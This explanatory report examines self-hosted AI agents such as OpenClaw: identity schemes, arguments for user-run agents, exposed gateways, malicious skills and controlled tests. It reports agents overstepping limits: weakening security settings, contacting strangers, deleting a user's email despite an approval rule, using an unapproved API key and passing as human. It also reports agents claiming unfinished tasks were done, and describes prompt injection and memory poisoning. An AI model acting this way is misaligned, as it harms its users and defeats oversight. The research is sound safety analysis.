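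More than 70 companies helped to write the seven parts, according to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology's *AI Enters the “Era of Collaboration”!* (2026). A registration service verifies an agent, opens an account for it, assigns it a unique code and issues its credentials, which the service can later suspend, restore or revoke. Two agents must authenticate each other before they interact. A revocation could therefore affect an agent's dealings with every party that relies on the service, whereas a site using Web Bot Auth can block an agent only from that site. The ministry's explanation concentrates on verifying the agent and leaves unclear how reliably each code can be traced to a person.

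TC260 released two more drafts on 29 July, one on AI browsers and one on security when agents interact. USITO's *TC260 Released Two Cybersecurity Standard Practice Guidelines* (2026) describes them as practices for companies that provide AI browsers, agent services and tools.

| Date in 2026 | Measure | Whom it addresses | Force |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 March | OpenClaw security guidance | Ordinary users, businesses, developers and cloud companies | Advice |
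| 31 March (draft), 1 July (final) | TC260 guide on deploying and using agents | Organisations; the draft also covered individuals, and the final guide may do so | Recommended practice |
| 8 May | Implementation opinions | Government departments and the agent industry | Policy direction that needs further rules |
| 22 May | Agent Interconnection standards | Developers, platforms and registration services | Guiding technical documents, which are not mandatory |
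| 29 July | TC260 drafts on browsers and agent interaction | Browser, agent-service and tool providers | Drafts, open for comment until 12 August |

None of these measures requires a private person to register an agent. They could still affect private operators if a regulator copied them into binding rules or a cloud company made them a condition of renting a server. Qiheng Chen of the Asia Society told the news site Domino Theory that Chinese regulators focus on large platforms and worry less about "the small potatoes".

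China also has less need for agent identifiers to trace people, because its Cybersecurity Law already requires companies to verify customers' real identities before providing internet access or letting them post. An agent that works through a person's account can therefore usually be traced to that person. Countries that allow anonymous accounts would have to create this link from scratch.

### Operators who do not register

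Operators who intend harm have the most reason to avoid identifying and registering their agents. A service can refuse unidentified agents only if it can tell that they are agents, and an agent that controls a normal web browser can look much like a person. People don't sign their requests either, so a missing signature doesn't show that a request came from an agent.

Suppose a forum receives 10,000 posts a day, 9,800 from people and 200 from agents, and 150 of the agents' posts carry valid identifiers. The forum must decide which of the other 9,850 posts came from agents. Software that catches 80% of the unidentified agents' posts and wrongly flags 1% of people's would block 40 posts by agents and 98 by people. The forum would have to accept those errors, tolerate unidentified agents or ask people for proof as well.

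Steven Adler, Zoë Hitzig and colleagues proposed such proof in 2024. Under their plan for personhood credentials, a trusted institution would give each person one credential that shows they are human without revealing who they are. A person could still lend the credential to an agent, but the limit of one per person would make it hard for an operator to pass off a thousand agents as a thousand people.

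A register could still help with careless operators. MJ Rathbun's operator did not hide that Rathbun was an agent, and might have registered it if GitHub had required it. But the operator was so protective of their own privacy that they might instead have passed the agent off as a person. Banks, which already identify their customers, could enforce a registration requirement more easily than a forum that anyone can join with a free email address.

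### Borrowed and stolen identifiers

A valid signature shows which key signed a message, but not who controlled the key. A malicious OpenClaw skill with broad access to the operator's machine might copy the key and attack people in the operator's name. An attacker can also misuse the agent without taking the key, by hiding instructions in a web page or email that the agent reads (prompt injection). The signature on the resulting message would be genuine, and the register would lead the victim to an operator who had also been attacked.

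An agent's key is harder to copy if it is tied to one machine. Google Cloud does this for agents on its own platform, and the security chip in many home computers can hold a key that software can't extract. But malicious software on the same computer may be able to use the chip to sign requests. Short expiry times limit the damage from a stolen credential, but they don't stop an operator from renting out a registered agent.

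The law could make registered operators answer for what happens under their identifiers unless they promptly report them stolen. In many places, the registered keeper of a car must pay its parking fines or name the driver. A similar rule would discourage operators from lending their identifiers and give them a reason to check the skills they install. It should excuse operators who can prove that someone hijacked a well-protected agent, or it would punish them for an attack they could not have prevented.

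### Pseudonyms and legal orders

Some operators, such as a dissident whose agent collects censored news, have good reasons to withhold their names. A compulsory register would also attract thieves. From 2007 South Korea had a similar rule for people, which required large websites to verify the identities of those who posted on them. In 2011 hackers stole the details of about 35 million users of one company's sites. The Constitutional Court struck down the rule in 2012, finding little evidence that it had reduced illegal posts.

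Pseudonymous credentials could reduce that risk. An issuer would check the operator's identity once and then give the agent a different pseudonym for each website. A site could confirm that the issuer had checked a real person and could recognise the agent when it returned, but two sites could not use the pseudonyms to link its activities. The issuer would connect a pseudonym to a name only under a legal order. Such a system could build on group signatures, which David Chaum and Eugène van Heyst described in 1991. Any member of a group can sign on its behalf without outsiders learning who signed, but a designated authority can find out.

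American drone rules use a simpler form of this idea and cover many hobbyists. The drone broadcasts an identification number that people nearby can receive. The Federal Aviation Administration can match the number to the registered owner and share the owner's details with the police, but the public can't look up the name.

A pseudonymous credential could have helped Shambaugh without any legal order. GitHub could have suspended the agent's pseudonym, and the issuer could have forwarded his complaint to the operator. He would have needed the operator's name only to sue. Operators would depend on the issuer and the courts to protect their identities, and would have little protection if their government can demand names at will. Requiring several independent bodies to approve each disclosure would make abuse harder, but it would also delay victims with legitimate claims, especially when the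 operator lives abroad.

### Who decides which identifiers count

Identification gives power to whoever decides which credentials to accept. The staff of a large website might let in agents with OpenAI's signature automatically but distrust one from agent.example because they have never heard of its operator. A careful hobbyist could then face more obstacles than a careless customer of a well-known company.

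A service could also use identifiers to exclude competitors. In November 2025 Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity, whose Comet browser could shop on Amazon for its users, partly because the browser's agent did not identify itself. Perplexity argued that the software acted for customers with their permission. Amazon has a legitimate interest in knowing when software uses its site, but an online shop that can recognise every agent can also block those that compare prices or ignore its adverts.

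Open systems let operators create identifiers without a large company's permission. Web Bot Auth, for example, works with any domain. *AWiki* (Chang, 2026) presents a more ambitious system based on decentralised identifiers, a World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) standard for identities that need no central registry. An operator installs AWiki as a skill, and the agent receives one identity that works across a network of independently run domains. Chang, who co-chairs a W3C community group on agent protocols, uses an OpenClaw agent as the example.

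In open systems, a banned operator can easily create another identity. A service can limit how much a new agent may post until it has a good record, but honest newcomers would face the same limits. Strict identity checks would give victims a more reliable way to reach the person behind an agent, but they would exclude operators who can't satisfy the issuer of identity credentials and would make that issuer a gatekeeper.

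Lawmakers could reduce this power by requiring large services to accept credentials from any issuer that meets published standards, and to give reasons when they refuse an agent. The EU has adopted a similar rule for people. Under its revised digital identity regulation, very large online platforms that require users to log in must accept the EU's digital identity wallet if a user chooses it. Users may also go by a pseudonym where the law doesn't require their real name. The rule doesn't require platforms to admit a user's agent.

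## The view that people should be free to run their own agents

Some people object to letting a website or a model company block an agent that a person runs for themselves. They consider these gatekeepers more dangerous than unregistered agents. Their view has roots in the free software movement. The Free Software Foundation's definition of free software begins with the freedom to run a program for any purpose. That freedom limits what the program's author may forbid, but it doesn't exempt the user from the law.

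The OpenClaw Foundation applies the idea to agents. In its July announcement, it promised "Your agent, your machine, your rules" and an agent that "answers to you and you alone". In February, Steinberger described the project as a home for people who "want a way to own their data".

### An agent that works only for its user

Kapoor, Kolt and Lazar (2025) made the fullest argument for this view in *Build Agent Advocates, Not Platform Agents*, six months before OpenClaw appeared. A platform agent belongs to a company that stands between users and sellers or publishers, and it serves that company's interests. An agent advocate represents only its user, and might run on the user's own hardware or in an encrypted private cloud.

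A platform agent asked to book a flight could favour airlines that pay the platform, and the traveller might never see the options it discarded. Shoppers can still compare prices themselves, but people who delegate the search will gradually stop checking. The agent would also have years of its user's messages and purchases to draw on. Targeted advertising works on average across billions of people and rarely changes what any one person does, but Kapoor and colleagues expect an agent with such intimate knowledge to influence individuals. That knowledge would also make it hard for users to switch to another agent. The platform could also enforce its own commercial rules with the same training that makes a model refuse harmful requests.

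A self-hosted agent avoids some of this. According to Fortune (2026), Steinberger built OpenClaw to be "local-first", with memories stored in plain text files on the user's hardware. The user can read those files and take them elsewhere. No vendor can withdraw the whole agent, because the operator can switch to another company's model. An outage or data breach at one company also can't cut off or expose every user's files at once.

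Running an agent at home gives its operator only partial privacy. Files stay at home, but a hosted model still receives whatever the agent sends it. A local model would avoid this, but in the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for OpenClaw*, Steinberger warned operators against weak local models because they are "very gullible" and attackers can easily trick them. An operator without a powerful computer therefore has to choose between privacy from the model company and better protection from attackers. Kapoor and colleagues expected capable local models to remain impractical for some time, so they proposed public funding for open models and computing power.

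They also favor using competition law, which could let regulators stop platforms such as Amazon from blocking users' agents, much as net neutrality rules stop internet providers from blocking websites.

Kapoor and colleagues concede that a company building loyal agents may later change direction. OpenClaw's history shows the pressure to do so. Steinberger was losing up to $10,000 a month on the project before he joined OpenAI, and Hindustan Times' *This Viral AI Project Went From Side Hustle to Coveted Prize* reported that the foundation's board would include someone from OpenAI. The MIT licence protects users better than any promise of independence because it lets them keep running and modifying the released code, whoever controls the project.

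### Small harms, sufficient law and the danger of central control

Supporters of user-run agents often treat three claims as one, though each could be true without the others: that the harms so far are small, that existing law and ordinary computer security can deal with them, and that central oversight would be worse than the agents.

Steinberger argued on the podcast that the harms were small. He thought people portrayed OpenClaw as much worse than it was, and compared using it to running a coding agent with the approval prompts switched off, as every engineer he knew did. Strangers had written to him in capital letters begging him to shut down Moltbook, which his interviewer, Lex Fridman, dismissed as bots that humans had prompted. The known cases look few beside the number of installations, but nobody counts the agents or the incidents, and victims who don't realise that an agent was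 involved can't report it.

The claim may also stop holding as AI becomes more capable. Steinberger was glad the controversy came in 2026 and not in 2030, when he thought AI could be actually scary. He agreed with Fridman that smarter models would be harder to trick but could do more damage.

The policy analyst Dean Ball, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Unless That Claw Is The Famous OpenClaw* (2026), called coding agents tools "made for grown-ups" and put almost all the blame for a compromised machine on the person who configured it. Steinberger similarly argued that most of the risk disappears if only one trusted person can talk to the agent and the gateway stays on a private network. Some users were not ready for that responsibility. When newcomers asked Steinberger what a terminal was, he told them not to use OpenClaw yet, but they installed it anyway.

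Steinberger also defended the software with figures in OpenClaw's *How OpenClaw Got Safer in Public*, counting 1,309 security reports between 10 January and 30 April 2026. The maintainers had closed 746 of them as invalid, including 95 of the 109 marked critical. Many described intended behaviour, such as the agent's ability to run commands. These numbers are a fair answer to exaggerated claims about bugs, but they are weak evidence about harm to strangers. If an agent publishes a false accusation using permissions its operator chose, the software has worked as designed and there is no flaw to report. Ball's rule also concerns damage to the operator's own machine, so a stranger still depends on finding an operator who can pay.

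Only the claim about central control would still hold if the harms became serious. Kapoor and colleagues expect agents to eventually handle most of what people do online. Whoever controls the agents could then watch and steer those activities, and prevent some of them. Today people can often break a platform's rule and argue about it afterwards, but that would be much harder if their agent refused to act.

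Kapoor and colleagues admit that a decentralised system is "riskier", and that agent advocates do nothing to stop malicious users and may embolden them. They still call advocates a Pareto improvement on the default path, meaning that some people would gain and nobody would lose, provided that suitable safety rules are in place. But a person harassed by a self-hosted agent is worse off if a platform would have stopped the same attack, so the claim holds only if the safety rules work about as well as the platform's control.

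### The oversight that supporters accept

Most supporters want some oversight. OpenClaw's maintainers accept safe defaults, approval prompts and a marketplace that blocks malicious add-ons from being installed. But they still let operators bypass the marketplace because, as they wrote in *Where OpenClaw Security Is Heading*, the project "should not pretend users do not own their own machines". The maintainers also admit that approval prompts arrive faster than people can read them, so users switch to "YOLO mode" and let everything through. They are trying to reduce the prompts by asking only when an action doesn't seem to fit the task.

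Supporters of this view also favour local logs. OpenClaw can record what an agent does, and an operator can route its traffic through a proxy, an intermediate server that shows which sites the agent contacts and can block some of them. All this information goes to the operator, so Shambaugh could learn from MJ Rathbun's logs only what the agent's operator chose to publish.

Community review has trouble keeping up with the code. Fridman credited Steinberger with 6,600 code changes in January 2026, about one every seven minutes, day and night. Vincent Koc, a core maintainer, acknowledged the problem in the title of his talk, *Dark Factory: OpenClaw Ships Faster Than You Can Read the Diff* (Koc, 2026). A diff is the list of lines a change alters. The New Stack's *NanoClaw's answer to OpenClaw is minimal code, maximum isolation* reports that Gavriel Cohen found nearly 400,000 lines of code in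 OpenClaw, much of it AI-generated, and an outdated package that he had written himself. He built the much smaller NanoClaw in response. His case supports both sides, since open code let an outsider find the problems, but only after many people had installed OpenClaw. The project now has full-time staff and runs automated tests on every proposed change, which should catch some mistakes that human readers would miss.

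The foundation has convened a council on agent identity, but an operator can still let an agent pass as a person. Steinberger recalled watching his own agent "happily click the 'I'm not a robot' button".

Kapoor and colleagues would go well beyond voluntary disclosure. They want agents to carry credentials before operating autonomously online, including a probably anonymised identifier that can be traced to a responsible person or company. Independent clearinghouses would process transactions between agents, look for fraud and collusion, and offer redress. They object to platforms owning the agents, but they agree with much of the case for identification.

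They don't expect clearinghouses to become the new platforms, because each would do only one job. But payment companies also have a narrow job, and in 2010 Visa and Mastercard stopped processing donations to WikiLeaks even though no court had ordered them to. A clearinghouse that could refuse an agent's transactions would have similar power.

### Whether local control protects anyone else

*Security, Privacy, and Ethical Risks in OpenClaw* (Jin, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a distinction from earlier security research between threats to an agent and threats through it. An attacker who steals the operator's passwords harms the operator, while an agent that sends abusive messages harms somebody else. Local control lets the operator reduce both dangers, but self-interest strongly motivates them only to protect their own data and money.

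Loyalty to the user can even make things worse for others. An agent that served only MJ Rathbun's operator would have had no reason to spare Shambaugh. Kapoor and colleagues complain that a company's guardrails restrict its customers, but these may also stop a customer from harassing someone. They give a lawyer as an example of a loyal representative, but lawyers are not allowed to help a client commit fraud, and courts and professional bodies can punish those who do. Nobody has equivalent power over an agent whose operator can rewrite its instructions.

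Local control has a mixed effect on other people's privacy. If an operator uses a local model, one fewer company receives a client's email. But the email may then sit in the agent's memory files on a badly protected laptop. The client has no say in either arrangement.

Agents controlled by a company can also misbehave. In October 2026 Willison noted that "rogue" activity by OpenAI's agents had appeared on Wikimedia projects, which include Wikipedia, though the people affected knew which company to contact.

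### The case against fully autonomous agents

Other researchers think some agents should not exist, whoever runs them. Mitchell, Ghosh and two colleagues at Hugging Face argue in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) that risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They divide AI systems into five levels, shown here with email examples added.

| Level | What the model controls | Example |
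|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing in the program's course | Summarises an email that the user supplies |
| Router | Which of several fixed paths the program takes | Marks an email as urgent or not |
| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what inputs | Looks up Tuesday in the calendar |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | Reads the inbox, checks the calendar and replies |
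| Fully autonomous agent | New code, which it writes and runs | Writes a program to open an attachment that none of its tools can read |

OpenClaw reaches the top level if its operator lets it run commands freely, and stays one level below if the operator allows only a few fixed tools. An early prototype shows why people want the extra freedom. On a trip to Marrakesh, Steinberger absent-mindedly sent it a voice message, although he had built it to handle only text and images. The agent worked out the file's format, converted it, found an OpenAI access key and used it to have the recording transcribed. Steinberger was delighted, but nobody had approved the use of that key or told the agent to send a private recording to a company.

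Mitchell and colleagues collected statements about agents from marketing, industry surveys, case studies and news reports, and sorted the benefits and risks under 14 values. They judged that more autonomy increases the risks to privacy, safety and security, because the agent takes more actions outside limits that people set. More autonomy can also make an agent more helpful and efficient, but they found "no clear benefit" in full autonomy and preferred systems that people keep some control over. As a warning, they cite a false alarm in 1980, when American computers reported more than 2,000 incoming Soviet missiles and people discovered the error by checking other warning systems.

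Mitchell and colleagues base the link between autonomy and risk on reasoning, and did not compare how often agents at each level cause harm. The link is plausible, but risk depends only partly on an agent's ability to write code. A fully autonomous agent on an isolated computer with no accounts may be less dangerous than a multi-step agent that can spend from a bank account. The bank account is Mitchell and colleagues' own example. A rule about access might therefore prevent more harm than a rule about autonomy.

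Mitchell and colleagues' argument is compatible with self-hosting. A person could run an agent at home and still approve its important actions, while a company could run a fully autonomous one in its data centre. The two views conflict over enforcement. Mitchell and colleagues want people to have reliable ways to override an agent, but an operator who can change the software can remove the limits its developers included. They also call for fully autonomous agents not to be developed, but that would not remove the copies of OpenClaw that people already have.

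### Banning OpenClaw at work

Employers can go further than developers, because they own the work computers and can discipline people who break the rules. An agent on an employee's laptop may be able to reach client files and company passwords. Forrester's *Ready For OpenClaw To Pry Into Your Environment And Grip Your Data* describes OpenClaw as a very powerful new actor with "zero guardrails". The security analyst who wrote the piece also admitted to almost installing OpenClaw.

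People who object to a ban usually cite that temptation. In February, a Mondaq legal commentary (2026) advised organisations not to rely solely on "bans that users will circumvent". It recommended naming autonomous assistants in workplace rules, because employees may not think that a general ban on unauthorised software covers a personal productivity tool. Employers could also search work computers and networks for signs of OpenClaw, explain the risks, and offer an approved alternative. The prediction that users will circumvent bans is sensible, but the commentary gives no figures for it. If an employee moved the agent to a home computer and connected it to a work email account, the employer's checks on its own laptops would miss it.

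A ban on employees' agents can reduce harm even if some employees keep using them secretly. If 100 employees run agents and 30 continue after a ban, the ban still reduces total expected harm unless each hidden agent is more than 3.3 times as risky as an open one. If 60 continue, the threshold falls to about 1.7. Hidden agents probably are riskier, since their operators can't ask the security team for help and have a reason to conceal mistakes. Offering an approved agent could make a ban more effective by giving employees less reason to hide one.

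A government that banned all self-hosted agents would face the same problem and, unlike an employer, would not control the computers. Steinberger could not persuade even beginners to wait, and concluded that "the cat's out of the bag". To enforce the ban effectively, officials would probably have to inspect what people run on their own machines, and many supporters of user-run agents want to prevent that kind of surveillance.

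## How well individual operators secure and supervise their agents

Someone who runs an agent at home takes on work that security staff would do at a company. They have to keep strangers out of the gateway, install updates, decide which skills to trust, limit what the agent can reach and notice when it does something wrong. People who want operators to be free to run their own agents and people who want operators to pay for the harm their agents cause both assume that an ordinary person can do most of this. Security companies have often measured how well operators keep strangers out, because anyone can scan the internet for open gateways. There is much less evidence about how well operators notice what their agents do wrong, which happens in private.

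### Gateways that strangers can reach

OpenClaw's gateway has a control panel, a web page where the operator can read conversations, change settings and manage keys. Operators normally open it on the machine that runs the agent. If the gateway also accepts connections from the internet, anyone who finds the address can reach at least the login page. Counts of these exposed gateways in 2026 range from under 5,000 to about 500,000, mainly because the people counting searched on different days and for different things.

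Censys, a company that scans the public internet, found 21,639 OpenClaw gateways on 31 January. Its *OpenClaw in the Wild* explains that the company searched for pages with either of the project's two earlier names in the title. The search would have missed a page that carried only the name OpenClaw, which was then a day old. The security company Bitsight checked OpenClaw's default port (the numbered channel on which it accepts connections) across the whole internet every day from 27 January to 8 February, according to Cruz's *OpenClaw🦞 (ex-Moltbot (ex-Clawdbot))*. Bitsight found more than 30,000 different gateways over that period. That total includes gateways that were online for a single day, so fewer were open at any one time.

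A third company, SecurityScorecard, first searched by page title and found 24,034. By the time it finished its report, a search for the small icon that browsers show on a tab had found 40,214, according to Techzine's *Over 40,000 OpenClaw agents vulnerable*. These gateways shared 28,663 internet addresses, and 23,505 of them showed an active control panel. A writer could therefore take three different totals from one investigation. The Japanese site Mynavi News (2026) got far fewer results, 4,765, in February from Shodan, a search engine for connected devices. *What Censys's OpenClaw Count Reveals That February's Headlines Did Not* (CyberDesserts, 2026) explains that such a search finds only programs that give their own name when contacted.

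The 500,000 figure is the least reliable. VentureBeat attributes it to Etay Maor of the security company Cato Networks, who ran a live search of Censys's data during an interview on 24 March. A week later, CyberDesserts searched Censys's data for OpenClaw gateways on four ports and found 63,070. Maor's search probably matched many things besides working gateways.

| Who counted | When in 2026 | What they counted | Result |
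|---|---|---|---|
| Censys | 31 January | Pages titled with one of the two earlier names | 21,639 |
| Cruz, for Bitsight | 27 January to 8 February | Different gateways seen on the default port on any day | Over 30,000 |
| Mynavi News | February | Shodan results for OpenClaw | 4,765 |
| SecurityScorecard | February | Gateways recognised by their icon | 40,214 |
| SecurityScorecard, as cited by CyberDesserts | February peak | Gateways recognised by their responses | 135,000 |
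| Maor, in VentureBeat | 24 March | Results of a live search of Censys's data | About 500,000 |
| CyberDesserts | 31 March | Gateways on four ports that Censys had just checked | 63,070 |

Censys's later counts are the best guide to the trend, because they come from one company. Help Net Security's *The internet's attack surface moves at very different speeds* (2026) gives two exposed panels on 11 January and 85,478 on 7 April. Sabin's *Companies are building with AI* (2026) gives just over 54,000, from a Censys study that used July data. If Censys counted the same way each time, the number fell by more than a third between April and July. Operators may have closed their gateways or stopped using OpenClaw, and a scan can't distinguish the two.

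CyberDesserts had already announced a 53% fall by the end of March and credited it partly to security warnings. But it compared SecurityScorecard's February peak with the result of its own search of Censys's data. Censys's own figure a week later was more than a third higher than that result.

Most of the exposed gateways that Censys saw in January required a token, a secret code that works like a password. Hinton (2026), in *Three In Four Exposed n8n Servers Run A Release With A Critical Flaw*, notes Censys's warning that exposure alone does not prove that a system is vulnerable or that anyone has broken into it. But the token could be very weak, since Cruz found that OpenClaw accepted the single letter "a". Attackers also look for these gateways. CyberDesserts cites 9,993 addresses that probed OpenClaw's default port on 31 March, a third of them already known to be malicious, although other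 programs use that port too.

SecurityScorecard and Censys disagree about whether operators or the software caused the exposure. Censys said that OpenClaw accepts only local connections by default, while SecurityScorecard, according to Techzine, said that it accepts them from everywhere. Cruz's walk through the installation supports Censys. The setup program asked where the gateway should listen, and anyone who then tried to reach it from the internet had to work around error messages. Most of these operators had probably overridden a safe setting, but some may not have understood what they were choosing. The option that opened the gateway to the whole internet on a rented server was called "LAN", which normally means a home or office network.

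Calculating a failure rate from these counts requires knowing how many people run agents. If OpenClaw had a million active gateways in April, Censys's 85,478 would be under 9% of them. The operators of the rest would have avoided this mistake, but might still have let their agents send email without approval. CyberDesserts points out that an operator who closes the port disappears from the count without changing what the agent is allowed to do.

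### Flaws and updates

A closed gateway doesn't protect an operator from flaws in the software itself. *A Security Analysis of the OpenClaw AI Agent Framework* (Suwansathit, Zhang and Gu, 2026) classifies 470 security advisories, each describing a flaw, filed against OpenClaw between 31 January and 15 April. The first 73 came from a coordinated audit that ended in mid-February. Another 150 followed in the last 12 days of February, while the maintainers were still merging earlier fixes, and the remaining 247 arrived between then and mid-April. An operator who read them all would have averaged about six a day.

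About a quarter of the advisories (121) concerned connections to the gateway, and 54 of those were critical or high in severity. Almost as many (119) concerned the links to messaging services. The recurring fault in these links was that OpenClaw recognised people by details that a sender could change, so an impostor could get in even if the operator had carefully listed who was allowed to instruct the agent. Only 11 advisories concerned the text that the model reads. That low number is probably misleading, because an advisory usually describes an error that a programmer can correct, and a model's tendency to follow planted instructions has no simple fix.

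The total of 470 is weak evidence of how dangerous OpenClaw is, since popular software attracts more people looking for flaws. Trackers also count in different ways. *ASTELD* (Li, Shu and colleagues, 2026) cites public trackers that listed more than 100 advisories by April.

Private operators can't fix these flaws themselves, but they can install updates that do. The release of 29 January fixed three serious ones, including one that let an attacker take over even a local-only agent if its operator clicked a malicious link. It also removed the option of running the gateway without a password. Most of the gateways in SecurityScorecard's scan were still on older versions, and Cruz saw the number running under the old name, Moltbot, keep rising after the change to OpenClaw. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Find 40,000+ Exposed OpenClaw Instances* put the vulnerable share at 63%, but SecurityScorecard's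 own article, *How Exposed OpenClaw Deployments Turn Agentic AI Into an Attack Surface*, gives 35.4%. The lower figure fits better with the 12,812 gateways that Techzine says attackers could have taken over completely, which is 32% of the 40,214.

These operators may be no slower to upgrade their software than professionals. Help Net Security reports that organisations running Jenkins, a common tool for building software, upgraded only 5% to 9% of their exposed servers a month. At that pace, upgrading half of them would take at least seven months. Users of Cleo, a file-transfer product, upgraded even more slowly until a ransomware gang claimed to have attacked it, and then most of them upgraded. Among exposed servers running n8n, a tool that connects AI agents to other services, 76% of those with a readable version number had at least one critical flaw. Holding home operators to the standard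 of a well-run company would therefore require more of them than many companies manage.

*Then there's prompt injection, a malicious email,* (Akhond, Khatun and Uddin, 2026) examines operators' own complaints about OpenClaw. It draws on more than 25,000 posts from 13 Reddit forums, dated January to July 2026. Two language models picked out 1,218 candidates, and human reviewers kept 162 that described a concrete security concern. Together with 180 security issues from OpenClaw's GitHub page, these posts contained 521 instances of 59 known types of weakness. Access control failures, leaked data and unsafe execution of commands were prominent. One Reddit post described an exposed gateway, a disabled sandbox, unencrypted passwords and inadequate logs.

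Akhond and colleagues treat these as unconfirmed reports of flaws. The sample also leaves out operators who never noticed a problem or never mentioned it on Reddit, so 162 posts out of 25,000 doesn't establish a rate below 1%. The researchers also extracted 543 suggestions from the comments, including sound advice to isolate the agent, limit its access and require human approval. Experienced operators evidently know good practice, but the comments don't show how many follow it.

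### Malicious skills

Operators also have to judge the skills they install. The first large audit of ClawHub, by the company Koi Security, found that 341 of 2,857 skills (12%) were malicious. All but six belonged to one campaign, which Koi called ClawHavoc. The often-quoted figure of 824 is a later total, from mid-February, which VentureBeat also credits to Koi. Li and colleagues give a total of 1,184 after the investigation widened.

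The totals count skills rather than victims. One campaign can publish hundreds of near-identical skills that few people install, while a single popular skill could affect thousands. ClawHub was also growing quickly, so a rising total doesn't mean a rising share of its skills. *Understanding and mitigating the risks of OpenClaw for non-technical users* (Zheng, Tan and Lin, 2026) reports that a later study by Koc and colleagues covered 67,453 submissions.

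That later study is more useful for judging what an operator can rely on. It compared three automatic scanners. Of the skills flagged by at least one scanner, more than 80% were flagged by only one, and 0.69% were flagged by all three. The scanners disagree partly because one searches for known malware and another for suspicious instructions, and some of the flags may be false alarms. Still, an operator learns fairly little from seeing that a skill has passed one scan.

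ClawHub's scanning did not put an end to malicious skills. In June, *Multiple malicious OpenClaw skills found online* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported more of them, including two that stole information from Macs. Honest authors also make mistakes, and VentureBeat cites Snyk's finding that 13.4% of 3,984 skills had critical flaws. The manual advises reading a skill before using it, which is good advice for programmers but almost no use to people who can't read code.

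### What agents did in controlled tests

An operator who keeps attackers out still has to catch the agent's own mistakes. In *Agent Meltdowns*, Jha, Triedman and colleagues (2026) gave agents simple file and web tasks with no attacker involved and simulated an ordinary error, such as a missing file, a dead link or a refused permission. In 1,297 of 2,000 runs (65%), the agent did something at least moderately unsafe while trying to finish the task. Agents searched files outside the task, weakened security settings or emailed people nobody had asked them to contact. In half of the unsafe runs, the agent did not report the behaviour to the user, so someone who relied on the agent's own summary would have missed it in about a third of all runs.

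During preparations for the study, an agent was asked to find a single text file on a researcher's website and failed. It then read every text file in the researcher's public code repositories, including one that contained test questions about biological weapons. OpenAI's systems flagged and blocked the account, and the university's administration and campus security became involved.

The 65% is a rate per error, and nobody knows how many such errors a home agent encounters in a week. Jha and colleagues tested programming and general-purpose agents, not OpenClaw, and used a language model to grade most of the behaviour against categories that people had reviewed. They found large differences between agent programs running the same model. When a web page was missing, the graders recorded the agent contacting other people without authorisation in 65 of 120 runs with HAL Generalist Agent and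 in none with Claw Code. The choice of software may therefore matter as much as the operator's attention. Having the model think for longer did not reduce the unsafe behaviour.

Wang, Tu and colleagues (2026), in *Your Agent, Their Asset*, tested OpenClaw on a Mac Mini connected to a real Gmail account, the payment service Stripe and local files. They wrote 12 scenarios in which the agent could leak private data or do something irreversible, such as refunding money, and ran each scenario five times on each of four models. They counted a run as a failure only if the agent carried out the harmful action without asking first. With a clean installation, the agent failed in 24.6% of runs on average, ranging from 10% with Claude Opus 4.6 to 36.7% with Gemini 3.1 Pro. After the researchers planted false or malicious content in the agent's memory, persona files or skills, the average rose to between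 64% and 74%, depending on which they altered.

Security researchers designed those scenarios to cause harm, so an operator shouldn't expect a quarter of ordinary requests to go wrong. The four models are also no longer the newest. The more lasting result is that the operator in this test had asked for nothing unusual in the session where the harm occurred. The cause was a change to the agent's files in an earlier session, which an operator could have found only by inspecting those files.

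Wang and colleagues also tried telling the agent to wait for approval before it changed its memory or persona files. The share of malicious changes that got through fell from 87% to 5%, but the share of harmless changes that got through, such as noting a contact's details, also fell, from 100% to about 6%. The researchers present this as a conflict between safety and an agent's ability to learn. The conflict may be less severe for an attentive operator, who could approve the harmless changes when the agent asked. But an always-on agent would then keep interrupting the operator, whose work it was meant to reduce, and the operator would have to recognise malicious changes.

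In a less formal experiment, twenty AI researchers spent two weeks trying to make six OpenClaw agents misbehave. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes eleven cases in which they succeeded and several in which the agents resisted. Some agents obeyed strangers or disclosed private information. One agent had no tool for deleting a confidential email, so it disabled its whole email program without properly checking that the information was gone. In several cases, agents reported that they had finished a task when the state of the computer showed otherwise. The experiment shows that these failures can happen, but not how often, because the researchers kept probing for weaknesses and then chose which cases to describe.

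Shapira and colleagues were surprised by how seldom their agents acted on their own initiative. The agents had heartbeats and scheduled jobs but rarely used them to pursue a goal, and they usually asked people for detailed instructions, even when told to work alone. Technical faults may partly explain this, since the timers often failed until the team installed an update on 10 February, but the agents' behaviour did not noticeably change afterwards. The case of MJ Rathbun is consistent with this finding, because its operator had explicitly told it to create its own jobs and not to ask questions. These cases suggest that in early 2026 an OpenClaw agent's independence came largely from the operator's instructions, and that an operator who wanted a more cautious agent could often have had one.

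### One expert's inbox

In February 2026 Summer Yue, who worked on AI alignment at Meta, described on X how an OpenClaw agent had started deleting Yue's email. Yue had asked it to suggest messages to archive or delete, but to take no action without approval. This had worked well on a small test inbox. The real inbox was much larger, and the conversation grew so long that the software summarized it to fit the model's limits. By Yue's account, the summary left out the instruction to wait for approval. Yue saw the deletions on a phone and sent several messages telling the agent to stop. When that didn't work, Yue ran to the Mac mini that hosted it.

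This is one person's account of a single failure, and the operator was the one harmed. But Yue had tested the agent first, required approval and watched it work, which is more than most operators are likely to do. The weak point was the approval rule, which existed only as a sentence in the conversation. If the agent had been allowed to read emails but not delete them, losing that sentence would have done no damage. Yue called it a rookie mistake, which seems harsh after weeks of successful testing.

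Zheng and colleagues describe a similar failure in which a user asked OpenClaw to organise old email and it deleted a large batch without asking what "organise" meant. They also cite an audit that rated 58.9% of the agent's recorded runs as safe overall, but none of those where the user's intention was ambiguous. People often give vague instructions, so operators would benefit from deciding what an agent must never be able to do before they give it tasks.

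### What the guidance asks of one person

The advice for operators is fairly consistent. TechRadar's *'The math is simple'* reports that Microsoft recommends not running OpenClaw on an ordinary personal or work computer. SecurityScorecard recommends isolating the agent, separating the network it uses, giving it as little access as possible and, according to Infosecurity Magazine, reviewing that access often. China's authorities gave their citizens similar instructions. Zheng and colleagues cite joint guidance from the cybersecurity agencies of several countries, including Australia, which listed autonomous agent frameworks among the critical attack routes of 2026.

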